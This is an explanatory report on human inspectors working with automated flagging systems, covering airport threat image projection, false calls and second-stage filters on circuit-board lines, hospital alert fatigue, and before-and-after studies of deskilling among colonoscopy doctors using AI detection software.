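Real bombs are so rare that a screener could work for years without seeing one. Many airports therefore use *threat image projection*, software that inserts a recorded image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener does not know which images will be altered. These projected threats and covert tests, in which officials send dummy weapons through the checkpoint, bring the share of images with prohibited items to between 2% and 4%.

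After each fictional threat, the screener learns whether she found it, and the airport records her hit rate. At many airports under EU rules, a screener whose hit rate falls below a minimum must have more training and pass a test before returning to work.

The method works only if screeners look for weapons rather than signs of editing. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 projected-threat images from one airport, and the screeners rated 34% as unrealistic. Some showed an object that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay at an odd angle. Others showed a weapon where no attacker would hide it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Such problems appeared in 8% of images of packed bags and 65% of images of loose items in trays.

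Screeners at that airport found 88% of the fictional threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues think this overstates how many real threats screeners would find, because unrealistic images should be easier to detect. They consider the score more useful for comparing screeners, and cite earlier work in which people who did well on fictional threats also did well on a certification test. Their study measured how realistic the images were. It did not test whether the method improves detection, which they infer from research on rare targets and feedback.

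A screener's score is also unreliable if it is based on too few images. For a screener who finds 88% of threats, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way after 20 images and about 6 after 100. A screener sent for retraining after one bad week may therefore just have been unlucky.

### What seeded defects would need

A production line could copy the method by slipping units with known defects into a reviewer's work. The number needed depends on the purpose. On the example line at a defect rate of 0.1%, only about 2% of flagged boards are defective. Raising that share to 16% would take about 86 seeded boards for every 10,000 made. In assisted review at a defect rate of 1%, raising the share of defective boards to 3% would take about 206.

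Fewer seeded boards are enough to detect a large drop in performance. Suppose a reviewer normally catches 90% of defects, and the plant investigates when she catches 13 or fewer out of 20. The plant would notice a fall to 50% about 94% of the time and wrongly suspect her about once in 400 checks. It would usually miss a fall to 80%, which takes about 100 seeded boards to detect with reasonable confidence.

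If the reviewer works from a screen, the plant can insert a stored photograph of a real defective board. This should look more natural than an edited image of a bag because boards of one type are nearly identical. Riz à Porta and colleagues describe a similar approach at airports, where experts check complete images in advance, but it works only where screeners cannot see the actual bag. A reviewer who handles the boards needs real defective ones. The plant must then track each one by serial number and stop it automatically, or a defective board could end up in a customer's product.

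The seeded defects should resemble real ones in type and difficulty. They should also be shown with the machine's usual errors, including misplaced marks, and in assisted review some should have no flag. Otherwise, reviewers will score well by following the machine. The plant should also add known good boards with false calls, because a reviewer could catch every seeded defect by rejecting everything.

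Immediate feedback would tell reviewers about the defects they missed. But seeding can make defects seem more common than they are, so reviewers lower their threshold for rejecting a board and scrap more good ones. Airports can accept more false alarms because a needless bag check takes a few minutes, but a factory has to consider the price of each good board it scraps.

### Bags and factory units compared

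| | Cabin baggage | Factory units |
|---|---|---|
| Defect or target rate | 2% to 4% with fictional threats and covert tests, and close to zero without them | Often under 1%, but 16% among flagged boards on the example line |
| Cost of an escape | Possibly an attack on an aircraft | From a cosmetic flaw to a serious injury |
| Time per item | About 7 seconds on average in a field study | About 5 seconds per board in the Siemens trial, and 15 to 22 per engine blade |
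| Breaks | At least 10 minutes away from the images after 20 minutes | The aviation rule does not apply |

The airport researchers can recommend referring every flagged bag, almost regardless of PPV, because a missed bomb is so serious. Their advice applies less well to a factory making a cheap product with harmless defects, which might reasonably let a reviewer clear flags and accept that some defective units will get through. It applies better to implants and brake parts, where a missed defect can also do serious harm.

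Fictional threats also helped test the rule on breaks. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 29* (2023) describes a four-month field study at a checkpoint where screeners worked in a separate room. The researchers randomly divided about 50 screeners into two groups. Screeners in one group changed tasks after about 20 minutes, as before, while those in the other group could continue for up to an hour but had to stop if they lost concentration. The analysis covered 41 screeners and 436,512 images.

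The hit rate fell significantly with time at 12 images a minute, but not at the average pace of 8.7. Screeners who answered a survey said that it became difficult to continue after about 39 minutes. The researchers suggest that screening for 30 to 40 minutes would be acceptable, at least in a quiet room where people can stop early. Letting people stop early may have made the results look better, since tired screeners could leave before their hit rates fell.

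Workers in the Siemens trial also judged about 12 boards a minute. Boards are easier to check than bags, so the same decline may not occur. But a plant that copies the airport's time limit without considering its own pace could set breaks too far apart. The plant could seed defects to find out when its reviewers start to miss more of them. The results would probably also show that some reviewers catch more defects than others. In the field study, differences between screeners explained more than five times as much of the variation in hit rate as time and pace did.

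## Records from inspection systems in use

An airport that inserts images of fictional threats into its X-ray scans can count how many each screener misses. Most factories have only a log of what the machine flagged and what the reviewer decided. These logs can cover months of real work, but they usually record the reviewer's decision as the correct answer.

The best public logs come from circuit-board lines. At some review stations, the operator handles the board itself. At others, software crops a small image around each suspected flaw, and the operator marks the flaw as true or false on a screen.

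### How many flags are false

*Data of automated optical inspection of surface-mounted technology electronic production* (Pfab, Eichler and colleagues, 2024) presents the log of one Siemens line in Bavaria. Over 132 days, the machine flagged 440,274 solder spots, and operators confirmed 4,622 of them, about 1%, as defects. That is about 3,300 flags and 35 confirmed defects a day. Workers in the Siemens trial took five seconds to judge a whole board. If each flag took that long, reviewing one day's flags would take more than four and a half hours, but the actual review times are unknown.

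The machine ran five inspection configurations. Operators confirmed 0.3% of the flags from one and 2.7% of those from another, so an average confirmation rate for the whole line is a poor guide to the rate for any one type of flag.

The line that Rao and colleagues studied belongs to the manufacturer Bitron, which released nine days of data for a 2022 competition. In *Application of Machine Learning Methods to Predict the Quality*, Schmidt, Dingeldein and colleagues counted more than 27,000 flagged components, of which the first operator rejected about 1.5%. In *Defect Detection in Printed Circuit Boards Using Semi-Supervised Learning*, Pham, Thoi and colleagues (2023) studied a different kind of inspection, for scratches and foreign material on finished boards.

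| Records | What counts as one flag | Number of flags | Share false, according to reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfab and colleagues | Solder spot | 440,274 | 99% |
| Schmidt and colleagues | Component | Over 27,000 | 98.5% |
| Rao and colleagues | Pin | About 24,000 | 96% |
| Pham and colleagues | Image of a suspected flaw | About 40 per board | 90% |

The second and third rows describe the same production line. The share of false flags also depends on whether flags are counted by component or by panel. Gaffet, Barbosa Roa and colleagues report in *A Hierarchical XGBoost Early Detection Method for Quality and Productivity Improvement* that Bitron makes its boards in panels of eight and that every panel in the data had at least one flag. Roughly 400 components were rejected, so at most about 400 of the 1,924 panels contained one. Up to about a fifth of flags could therefore be real when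 counted by panel, compared with 1.5% when counted by component.

Vendors' figures need the same care. Mycronic, which sells a filter for false calls, gives an example in which eight of ten flags are false, and says a 50% to 90% cut in false calls is realistic. Siemens says its own software improved initial first-pass yield, the share of boards that pass without a flag, by 42% at its plant in Rastatt. A buyer could check such claims by counting flags per spot and per board on the same product before and after installing the software. The buyer would also need someone to inspect a sample of the discarded flags, because discarding flags raises first-pass yield whether or not the boards are good.

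At Bitron, a second operator uses a microscope to check components the first operator has rejected, which provides a rare check on a reviewer's mistakes. Of 347 rejected components with a final label, 122 (35%) had no defect. The first operator had wrongly rejected only about one in 220 of the good components she saw, but so few flagged components were defective that these errors made up about a third of her rejections. The records do not show how many defective components she passed.

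The machine's log could have helped the inspector. Components with a confirmed defect averaged 4.4 log entries, while those she had wrongly rejected averaged 1.1. A station could display a component's number of entries beside each flag, although a component flagged only once can still be defective.

### What a second model removes

A *second-stage filter* uses the measurements or image behind each flag to discard likely false calls before they reach the reviewer. The version described by Evertiq, an electronics trade outlet, discards only flags that the software classifies as false with high confidence.

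If the filter discards a share *v* of the false calls and a share *s* of the true flags, the odds that a remaining flag is real rise by a factor of

(1 − *s*) / (1 − *v*).

A filter that just met Pfab and Rothering's target, discarding 40% of the false calls and 1% of the real defects, would raise PPV on the Siemens line only from about 1% to 1.7%. To reach the example line's 16%, it would have to discard about 95% of the false calls. A filter can therefore reduce the reviewer's workload much more easily than it can make the flags credible.

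Pfab and Rothering tested several filters on the Siemens log. They trained the models on part of the log's first half and tested them on a random sample of the rest of that half. Two models met the target on average over ten runs. The researchers then applied both to the second half in five consecutive slices, as if the factory had installed them.

Both models failed from the first slice. One discarded between 5% and 9% of the real defects, and the other between 10% and 15%. They still removed 40% to 78% of the false calls, so a manager who tracked only the workload would have thought they were working well. The production data had changed over time, but the random test sample did not show this because it came from the same period as the training data.

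Accuracy would not have helped in choosing a filter, because a dummy model that called every flag false was right 99.2% of the time, more often than all but one of the trained models. Setting the threshold in hindsight would also have been misleading. The best model could then have removed 92% of the false calls in the test sample while staying within the 1% limit, but a factory has to set its threshold before it knows which flags are real.

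Suppose the example line installed a filter that performed like the worse model in its worst slice, discarding 15% of the true flags and 65% of the false ones. The reviewer's workload would fall from 590 boards to about 250, and PPV would double to 32%. But 14 defective boards would escape without her seeing them. If she recognises 90% of real defects, she would stop 73 defective boards instead of 86.

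The filter could still reduce escapes if fatigue was making her miss many defects. If she had been catching only 50% of them, she would need to catch at least 59% of the defects the filter keeps to make up for those it discards. An improvement is plausible, because screeners in the baggage trials acted on more flags when PPV was higher. But the studies of these filters measured the models' errors, not the reviewers', so they cannot show whether reviewers improve.

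Other published results are hard to convert into escape rates. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026) cites a semiconductor system by Haddad and others whose final stage accepted 99.44% of good units, and 98.2% of the units it accepted were good. If the test had equal numbers of good and defective units, the system accepted about 2% of the defective ones. If good units outnumbered defective ones ten to one, it accepted about 18%. The paper also warns that over-aggressive filtering can suppress genuine defects.

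A filter is also hard to check because, as Pfab and Rothering point out, monitoring requires correct labels, which the filter is meant to stop people from producing. They suggest reviewing a random sample of the discarded flags. On the Siemens line, a filter as poor as the one above would discard around 2,200 flags a day, about five of them for real defects. The plant would have to review about 1,200 discarded flags for a 95% chance of finding at least one real defect. Testing the filter with known defects would take fewer reviews, but it would work only if those defects resembled the current week's.

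### Learning from the reviewer's verdicts

Siemens says its filter learns from manual inspection findings. The station produces thousands of these labelled examples without extra work. But if an inspector clears a real defect, the model learns it as an example of a good board.

Pham and colleagues, one of whom works for the maker of the inspection machine, tested how mislabelled training images affect a model's error rate. They trained an ordinary model on 4,000 labelled images, and it misclassified about 11% of the test images. When they deliberately mislabelled 9% of the training images, its error rate rose by about four percentage points. With the same share mislabelled, the error rate of a second model, which also learned from about 17,000 unlabelled images, rose by less than half a point. But with 12.5% of the labels wrong, the second model did no better than the ordinary one.

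Real reviewers' mistakes could do more harm than that percentage implies. If a tired reviewer on the example line clears half of the 95 defective boards in her pile, only 8% of her 590 labels are wrong. But if most of the defective boards she clears have hairline cracks, the model may learn that hairline cracks are acceptable.

Testing the model against her verdicts would not reveal the problem, because every copied mistake would count as a correct answer. The filter would also make the mistake permanent, because a rested reviewer who might have caught the next cracked joint would never see the board. Before training a filter, a plant should have a second person inspect some of the cleared boards and correct the labels.

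Predicting the operator's verdicts is difficult. The competition scored models by F1, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the operator and falls when a model misses the operator's rejections or rejects components the operator accepted. On new data, the winning model, by Gaffet and colleagues, scored 0.67. Schmidt and colleagues' model scored 0.38, down from 0.66 in their own validation. Part of the disagreement may come from operators who judged similar components differently, but with only one verdict per component, nobody can measure how much.

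### Fewer looks at the part

*AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (Ünal, Okasha and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer arrangement at the Silverline kitchen-appliance factory in Turkey. A robot arm moves a camera over the glass and metal surfaces of each cooker hood. A trained model marks suspected defects on the operator's screen and sounds an alert, and the operator decides whether to accept the hood. A second robot runs functional tests.

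The defect detector was about 85% accurate. Most of its errors were false alarms on white hoods, where it mistook the lit icons on the buttons for defects. Quality checks now take 61 seconds per hood instead of 82, and one operator runs a station that used to need three. Operators reported significantly less mental demand, and an eye tracker recorded 82% fewer looks at the part. The paper's abstract describes this figure as a reduction in viewing time, but a person can look less often and for longer, so the two measures are different.

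Ünal and colleagues considered 85% acceptable for a pilot because the operator checks every flagged region. This check can catch false calls but not missed defects, which aren't flagged. At 85% accuracy, a detector that judges 1,000 surfaces makes 150 errors. If 15 of those are misses and the rest are false calls, it misses 5% of defective surfaces when there are 300 of them, but 30% when there are only 50. The paper gives neither the detector's miss rate nor the operators' accuracy before and after the change, so the effect on how many defects get past inspection is unknown.

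In the chocolate-mould experiments and in Bertović's report-checking study, less checking was associated with more missed faults. Looking at the hoods less often could still be a relief for inspectors, because they usually find nothing when they glance at a good hood, and the camera covers the same surfaces without fatigue.

Knowing where operators direct their remaining looks would help to settle the question. If they look only at marked spots, only the camera checks the rest of the hood. If they still scan the unmarked surfaces, they may catch some of the defects the camera misses. An eye tracker can record where operators look as well as how often. The plant could then add a few hoods with known defects that the camera misses and see whether operators find them.

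Operators remained confident in their ability to do the job, but their scores for readiness to use technology were lower with the new cell. Some said they felt less directly engaged and were cautious about leaving quality decisions to the AI. The number of operators surveyed is not reported. The robots also changed several tasks at once, so the reduced mental demand cannot be attributed to the camera alone.

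At the German plant in EU-OSHA's 2023 case study, a filter removes probable false alarms, so workers there also had fewer alarms to check. Interviewees reported less screen time, more frequent breaks, better concentration and fewer errors. However, the agency interviewed at most five people for each case study and gives no figures for these effects, and the plant had only recently introduced the system. If the filter discards a real fault, workers never see it, so it might not count as anyone's error.

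The two factories reduced human checking in different ways. At the German plant, the filter's threshold determines which workpieces skip the manual test, so engineers can estimate the risk by testing some of them. At Silverline, each operator decides how much of the hood to look at, and that amount can change over months without anyone adjusting a setting.

### Workload and repetition in hospital logs

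The Siemens log covers more than four months, but its published description lists no column that identifies the reviewer, so it cannot show whether an individual's behaviour changed. Hospitals have better records for this purpose. Their software warns clinicians about problems such as drug interactions and logs whether they accept or override each alert. The *override rate* is the share of alerts they override.

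Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, used such records to test two explanations for high override rates. One is cognitive overload, in which people have too much complex work and too many uninformative alerts to sort through. The other is desensitisation, in which people respond less because they have seen the same alert many times. The researchers examined drug alerts and reminders about recommended care, and found that acceptance fell as alerts were repeated. This does not prove that clinicians were tired of the alerts, because a doctor learns nothing new from a second alert about a drug she has already considered, and ignoring it may be sensible.

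Evidence on workload is weaker. A July 2026 review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, cites a study of British hospitals by Slight and others. Nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them and reported a greater loss of vigilance than nurses who received fewer than ten. The study compared different nurses at a single point in time and relied partly on their own reports. Nurses with more alerts may have worked on wards where more of the alerts were useless.

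Patient monitors show a similar pattern. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found 48 studies of alerts from wearable devices. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed. In some studies, staff ignored alarms or switched them off. A board reviewer may be able to cope with more flags than a nurse can with alarms, because the alarms interrupt nurses during other work, while the reviewer has no other task when a flag arrives.

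Repetition may be a greater danger in a factory than in a hospital. One component accounted for almost 30% of the flags in Bitron's data, or roughly 1,000 entries a day. A reviewer could easily learn to clear those flags without looking. When an alert repeats for the same patient, the doctor may already know the answer, but each flag on that component concerns a different board, which may have a real defect.

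A plant could test the effects of workload and repetition separately. It could reduce the workload by sending half the flags to another reviewer, keeping the mix the same. To test repetition, it could give one reviewer all the flags but shuffle the images so that the same component rarely appears twice in a row. Including known defects among the flags would show which change improved the hit rate. If most of the problem came from one component, correcting its inspection limits would be cheaper than hiring another reviewer.

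Hospitals have also tried software that learns how each prescriber responds to alerts and suppresses some of them accordingly. The July 2026 review reports that this has worked only in feasibility studies at single sites. The software has the same weakness as a filter trained on a reviewer's verdicts, because if a doctor had stopped reading an important alert, the software would learn to hide it.

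### Reading an override rate

An override rate rises when people get tired and when the alerts get worse. Clinicians may also ignore alerts without being tired of them. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study from February 2026, some staff said they did not rely on poor alerts and so felt no fatigue from them. Others quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another purpose, though they might have accepted the same alerts at a better time.

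The example line shows how badly the rate can mislead. In each row of the table, the reviewer clears 95% of the false calls.

| Situation | Flags per 10,000 boards | Override rate | Defective boards the reviewer releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect rate 1%, reviewer catches 90% of flagged defects | 590 | 81% | 9 or 10 |
| Defect rate falls to 0.5%, reviewer unchanged | 545 | 88% | About 5 |
| Defect rate stays at 1%, reviewer now catches 50% | 590 | 88% | 47 or 48 |

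The second row describes a factory that has improved, and the third describes a tired reviewer whose work has become much worse. The override rate is the same in both rows, but the tired reviewer releases ten times as many defective boards. The number of flags differs by only 8%, which a change in lighting or material could easily hide.

For the same reason, the 99% clearance rate on the Siemens line proves neither fatigue nor good judgement. If the operators had missed as many defects as they caught, the true PPV would be about 2%, but the PPV calculated from the log would still be 1%. Pfab and colleagues warn that an unknown share of the labels are wrong, and that this share may change over time.

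Reinspecting cleared flags would distinguish the two cases. A random sample of 100 cleared boards would typically contain about one defective board in the table's second row and nine in the third. Real defects are rarer on the Siemens line, but if operators there were missing half of them, a sample of 300 cleared flags would have about a 96% chance of including at least one. The second inspector should also receive some rejected boards, so that she cannot assume her colleague cleared them all.

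Later tests provide another check on the reviewer's verdicts if the plant can match the two by serial number. If a board fails an electrical test at a joint the reviewer cleared, she probably missed a defect. But a cracked joint may still conduct in the factory and fail only in use, so a passed test does not prove that her verdict was right. Customer returns reveal some of these failures, but months later and only if someone traces the fault to the joint.

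Review times can help explain a drop in the hit rate if the station records them. The timestamp in the Siemens log marks when the board entered the inspection machine, so it cannot show how long the operator looked. Even when review times are recorded, a faster verdict could come from either practice or neglect. If a reviewer speeds up equally on real defects and false calls, and her hit rate on known defects falls, neglect is the more likely explanation. If she speeds up only on false calls and her hit rate holds, she has probably learned to recognise them.

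## Before-and-after studies of inspectors' skill

Station logs record how inspectors perform with the machine running, so they cannot show whether months of working with its flags have weakened inspectors' ability to work without it.

### Three losses that look alike

An inspector may miss defects when the software is down because her skill has faded, which is deskilling in the strict sense. If she was hired after the software was introduced, she may never have acquired the skill. Or she may still be able to find the defects but make less effort, because she has got used to quick looks or assumes the software will be back tomorrow.

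The difference matters because an instruction to slow down might restore effort within a shift, but an inspector whose skill has faded needs practice, and a newcomer who never learned the skill needs training.

A plant could distinguish faded skill from withheld effort or a greater reluctance to reject by testing experienced inspectors on units whose defects it already knows. It would test them unaided before installing the machine and again some months later. On the same dates, it would test inspectors on a similar line without a machine, to estimate how much scores would have changed anyway. In the later round, it would time how long inspectors look at each unit, then repeat the test after telling them that the score counts. If their hit rate recovers at once, they had been withholding effort. If they look as long as before and still miss more defects, their skill has probably faded. The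 set should also include good units, because inspectors who have only become more reluctant to reject will miss more defects but also reject fewer good units.

New inspectors have no earlier score for comparison, so the plant would have to randomly assign them to train with or without the machine and then test both groups unaided.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the hit rate from 90% to 80%, a before-and-after test needs inspectors to judge about 200 defective units in each round. Adding a comparison line raises this to about 340 per line per round, for example 17 inspectors judging 20 defective units each.

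### What factories have recorded

No published study seems to have measured factory inspectors' unaided skill before and after their factory introduced automated inspection, although some companies may have done so privately. The evidence from factories comes from interviews and workshops instead.

*A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling* (Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues, 2025) draws on two years of work with technology suppliers and manufacturers in fields that included cars, aerospace and coatings. It describes inspectors' duties moving from looking at parts towards deciding on corrective action and revising the inspection criteria. In the arrangement it proposes, software checks samples continuously, and people step in when an alert sounds or when they choose to look. Inspectors would then see the unusual cases and the trends, but far fewer ordinary parts.

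Oppermann and colleagues are also concerned about *tacit knowledge*, which inspectors use every day but find hard to put into words. For example, an inspector may know from the way a coating reflects light that the spray nozzle needs cleaning, even though this isn't in any manual. They recommend recording such knowledge in documents, by observing inspectors at work, and even through games. They want it to stay accessible to people, not only to the model.

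Their position paper reports no measurements of skill. It supports the claim that manufacturers worry about losing expertise, but not that their inspectors have become less skilled. Materials testers share the worry. *Human Factors in Non Destructive Testing* (Bertovic, 2025), a talk by the researcher whose report-checking experiments appear above, listed skill degradation among the main challenges of bringing AI into the field.

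Oppermann and colleagues also cite *The vicious circles of skill erosion* (2023), by Rinta-Kahila and others, a case study of an organisation that did not notice its staff had lost skill until it withdrew an automated system. The late discovery isn't surprising, because while such a system is running, the work is done correctly and staff don't have to do it without help.

### Nineteen doctors in Poland

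Hospital studies have come closer to measuring changes in skill properly. In a colonoscopy, a doctor draws a camera back through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the live image. This is assisted review, but the doctor also steers the camera, and neither doctor nor software can find a growth that stays hidden behind a fold.

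Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software at the end of 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the software switched on or off automatically according to the date. The researchers compared unaided examinations from roughly the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after, excluding the first 100 examinations at each centre, when doctors were still getting used to the software. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

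Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without it, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The rate fell by six percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points. At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients.

On days with the software, the rate was 25.3%. A hospital that compared only its aided and unaided days would have credited the software with a gain of 2.9 points, even though doctors had found more before it was installed. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the same kind of comparison has inflated the benefit in some randomised trials, if doctors in the control group used AI on other days. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a critique of the study, Zhou (2025) replies that supporting this claim requires checking how each trial was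 set up. A factory can avoid the problem by recording a baseline before installation, since switching the machine off for a week later does not recreate one.

### Fewer adenomas, or doctors who miss more?

The study counted the share of patients in whom a doctor found an adenoma, but nobody knows how many patients had one. Like a factory's override rate, that share can fall either because people miss more or because there is less to find.

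Patients in the later period were somewhat younger (a median of 59 years compared with 62), and younger people have fewer adenomas. More of them were men, who have more adenomas than women. The estimated effect hardly changed when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. But they could adjust only for what they had recorded, and they did not know why 37% of the patients had come for an examination.

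Among patients with at least one adenoma, the doctors found an average of 1.91 adenomas before and 1.92 after. This fits a change in patients slightly better than a change in doctors, because if the doctors had been overlooking more adenomas in general, they should have found slightly fewer in these patients too. But the margin of error, about a third of an adenoma either way, is too wide to tell which explanation is right.

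Workload is another possible explanation. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of examinations nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, and that busier doctors may be more tired or hurried. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. If so, waiting-list patients replaced screening patients, and the doctors' total work may not have grown much. The figure of 795 is also odd, because each centre supplied between 197 and 201 examinations. That would be a surprising coincidence if the study took every eligible patient, and Zhou notes that the paper does not describe the selection in detail. The doubling is therefore poor evidence of overwork, but the waiting-list patients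 strengthen the objection about patient mix.

The fall was also very uneven. The later figures here follow from the totals that the paper gives for each centre.

| Centre | Before | After, without the software | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.9 |

Rates fell furthest at the two centres where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could be *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That would explain why the fall was concentrated in two centres, but it explains the overall fall less well, unless all four centres happened to start from a good quarter. The rate for the five women doctors also fell more, from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough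 to be due to chance. The five women therefore account for about two thirds of the shortfall.

A comparison group would have resolved much of this uncertainty. The study had no figures for the same months from centres without the software, so it cannot rule out a seasonal dip or some other change that affected everyone.

Even if the fall is real, it may not be a loss of skill. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose their skill in three months, and thinks the doctors may have changed their habits. The researchers' own explanation is similar. They suppose that people who come to depend on AI become less motivated and less focused without it. In The Hospitalist, they call the result "a genuine change in behavior". The study has no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would help test this explanation. If they had hurried on days without the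 software, reduced effort would be the likely cause of the fall.

The journal printed several letters in December 2025. In one, which has the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who can rely on a tool for one part of a task practise that part less and attend to other parts. They call this *skill reallocation* and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when the tool fails or misleads them. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe the study as hypothesis-generating and ask for trials to test whether the effect is real.

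### Three years in Japan

A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), found no such decline. It followed one Japanese hospital from January 2021 to December 2023. The hospital had put detection software in half of its examination rooms, so its doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers matched 2,356 patients from rooms with the software to 2,356 similar patients from rooms without it. The *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53.

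Okumura and colleagues classed doctors as high detectors if they had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the software was introduced. In rooms without the software, the high detectors maintained a higher detection rate, and the low detectors showed no significant change.

They tracked this with a *cumulative sum* chart, which quality engineers also use. It keeps a running total of how far results lie above or below a target. A plant that copies the method should watch how steeply the line climbs, not just whether it does. If the target is 25% and a doctor's rate falls from 40% to 30%, the total still grows, but more slowly.

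Three years is also long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, which could hide a loss. An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, finds the study reassuring but notes that it covers a single centre and that developers of the software were on the research team. (The editorial also says that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors. In fact, every doctor in that study was experienced.)

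In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) interpret the Japanese data differently. Doctors had found more of the dangerous growths without the software than with it, and had found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. Henry and East suggest that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. If they are right, the harm is not a loss of skill but occurs while the software is running, as it did when misplaced frames led baggage screeners to miss knives.

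*Reply to Henry and East*, from the Japanese group, gives cancer rates of 1.8% without the software and 0.7% with it, and rates of 4.6% and 3.0% for high-grade adenomas, the ones closest to cancer. It attributes the gap to unmeasured differences between the patients. The cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, and doctors hardly need software to see growths of that size. The reply also reports 31 cancers without the software and 16 with it, and 79 and 72 high-grade adenomas. If each group had 2,356 patients, these counts do not match the percentages, because 31 would be 1.3% and 79 would be 3.4%. With groups of that size, the gap in high-grade adenomas almost disappears and the gap in cancers shrinks, though chance would still not easily explain the gap in cancers.

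On deskilling itself, the reply says that studies have differed too much in length, patients and method to allow a definite conclusion.

### Taking the software away in Norway

In both Poland and Japan, doctors kept using the software between their unaided examinations. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) took the software away after a period of use. Mori was also senior author on the Polish study. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies across three phases in a fixed order, before, during and after using the software. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp that the doctor estimated to be 5 mm or larger.

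| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors and made no significant difference to the others. After the software was removed, neither group's unaided detection differed significantly from its starting point.

The Norwegian and Polish results don't necessarily conflict. For the experienced doctors, the Norwegian margin of error runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, and the Polish one runs from a fall of 10.5 points to a fall of 1.6. A true loss of two to five points would fit both.

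The two studies also measured different things. In Poland, doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination after the software was introduced as before, so the adenomas they no longer found were probably small. A count of polyps of 5 mm or more would leave out some of these.

Timing may matter more. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect is strong while doctors alternate between aided and unaided work and disappears some time after the software is removed. If so, reduced effort explains the effect better than lost skill, because a doctor who knows she must now manage alone has good reason to search properly. An average over the whole last phase could hide a dip in its first weeks. However, the Japanese doctors also alternated and showed no decline, so alternation alone cannot be enough to cause one.

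Individual results are even harder to interpret. One experienced Norwegian doctor's rate fell from 36.1% to 28.5%, and even with more than 200 examinations in each phase, the drop could be due to chance. A difference like that would not justify sending a plant inspector for retraining.

### Learners

Newcomers may learn to watch for the software's marks and never learn to search. The Norwegian figures show little sign of this, but they cannot rule it out. The less experienced doctors reached the last phase an average of about 17 months after the first, and ordinary experience gained in that time could have hidden any harm. Three of these seven doctors also performed 25 or fewer examinations after the software was removed.

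Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report a benefit from training with detection software. At a Polish centre, three doctors trained with the software and three without it, each under supervision for at least 500 procedures. In the first 1,000 examinations that each doctor then performed without supervision or software, those who had trained with the software found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found more sessile lesions, flat growths that are easy to overlook (12.5% compared with 7.1%).

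This result is less certain than the 6,000 patients make it look, because the study compared only three doctors with three others. Even if training made no difference, there would be a one in 20 chance that the three best detectors all came from the software group. Nobody assigned the doctors to the groups at random. The incomplete records suggest that doctors who had trained with the software took about a minute longer over each inspection, and Orzeszko and colleagues think its frequent alerts had taught them to look thoroughly. The training may have increased the doctors' effort more than their skill at detection.

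*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), a paper from outside medicine, names two effects in its title that a factory would want to measure separately. An inspector who stops searching early has lost persistence, but she may still recognise every defect she looks at.

### What carries over to a production line

A doctor using detection software still searches every patient's bowel. A reviewer who sees only flagged boards gets far less practice at searching, so her ability to search could fade faster than the doctors' did. She still practises judging whether a dull joint is a real defect, several hundred times per 10,000 boards. A fair test would score searching and judging separately, by marking the suspect joint on some boards and leaving it unmarked on others.

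How much the loss would matter depends on how often she has to work without the software. If her unaided hit rate fell by the same proportion as the Polish doctors' detection rate, it would go from 90% to 71%. On a day when the software was down and inspectors checked 10,000 boards by eye, 29 defective boards would escape instead of 10. The loss may not matter at a plant that can stop the line until the software is back, but it does matter at one that must keep running, and at any plant that relies on assisted review to catch defects the software misses.

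### Keeping the skill

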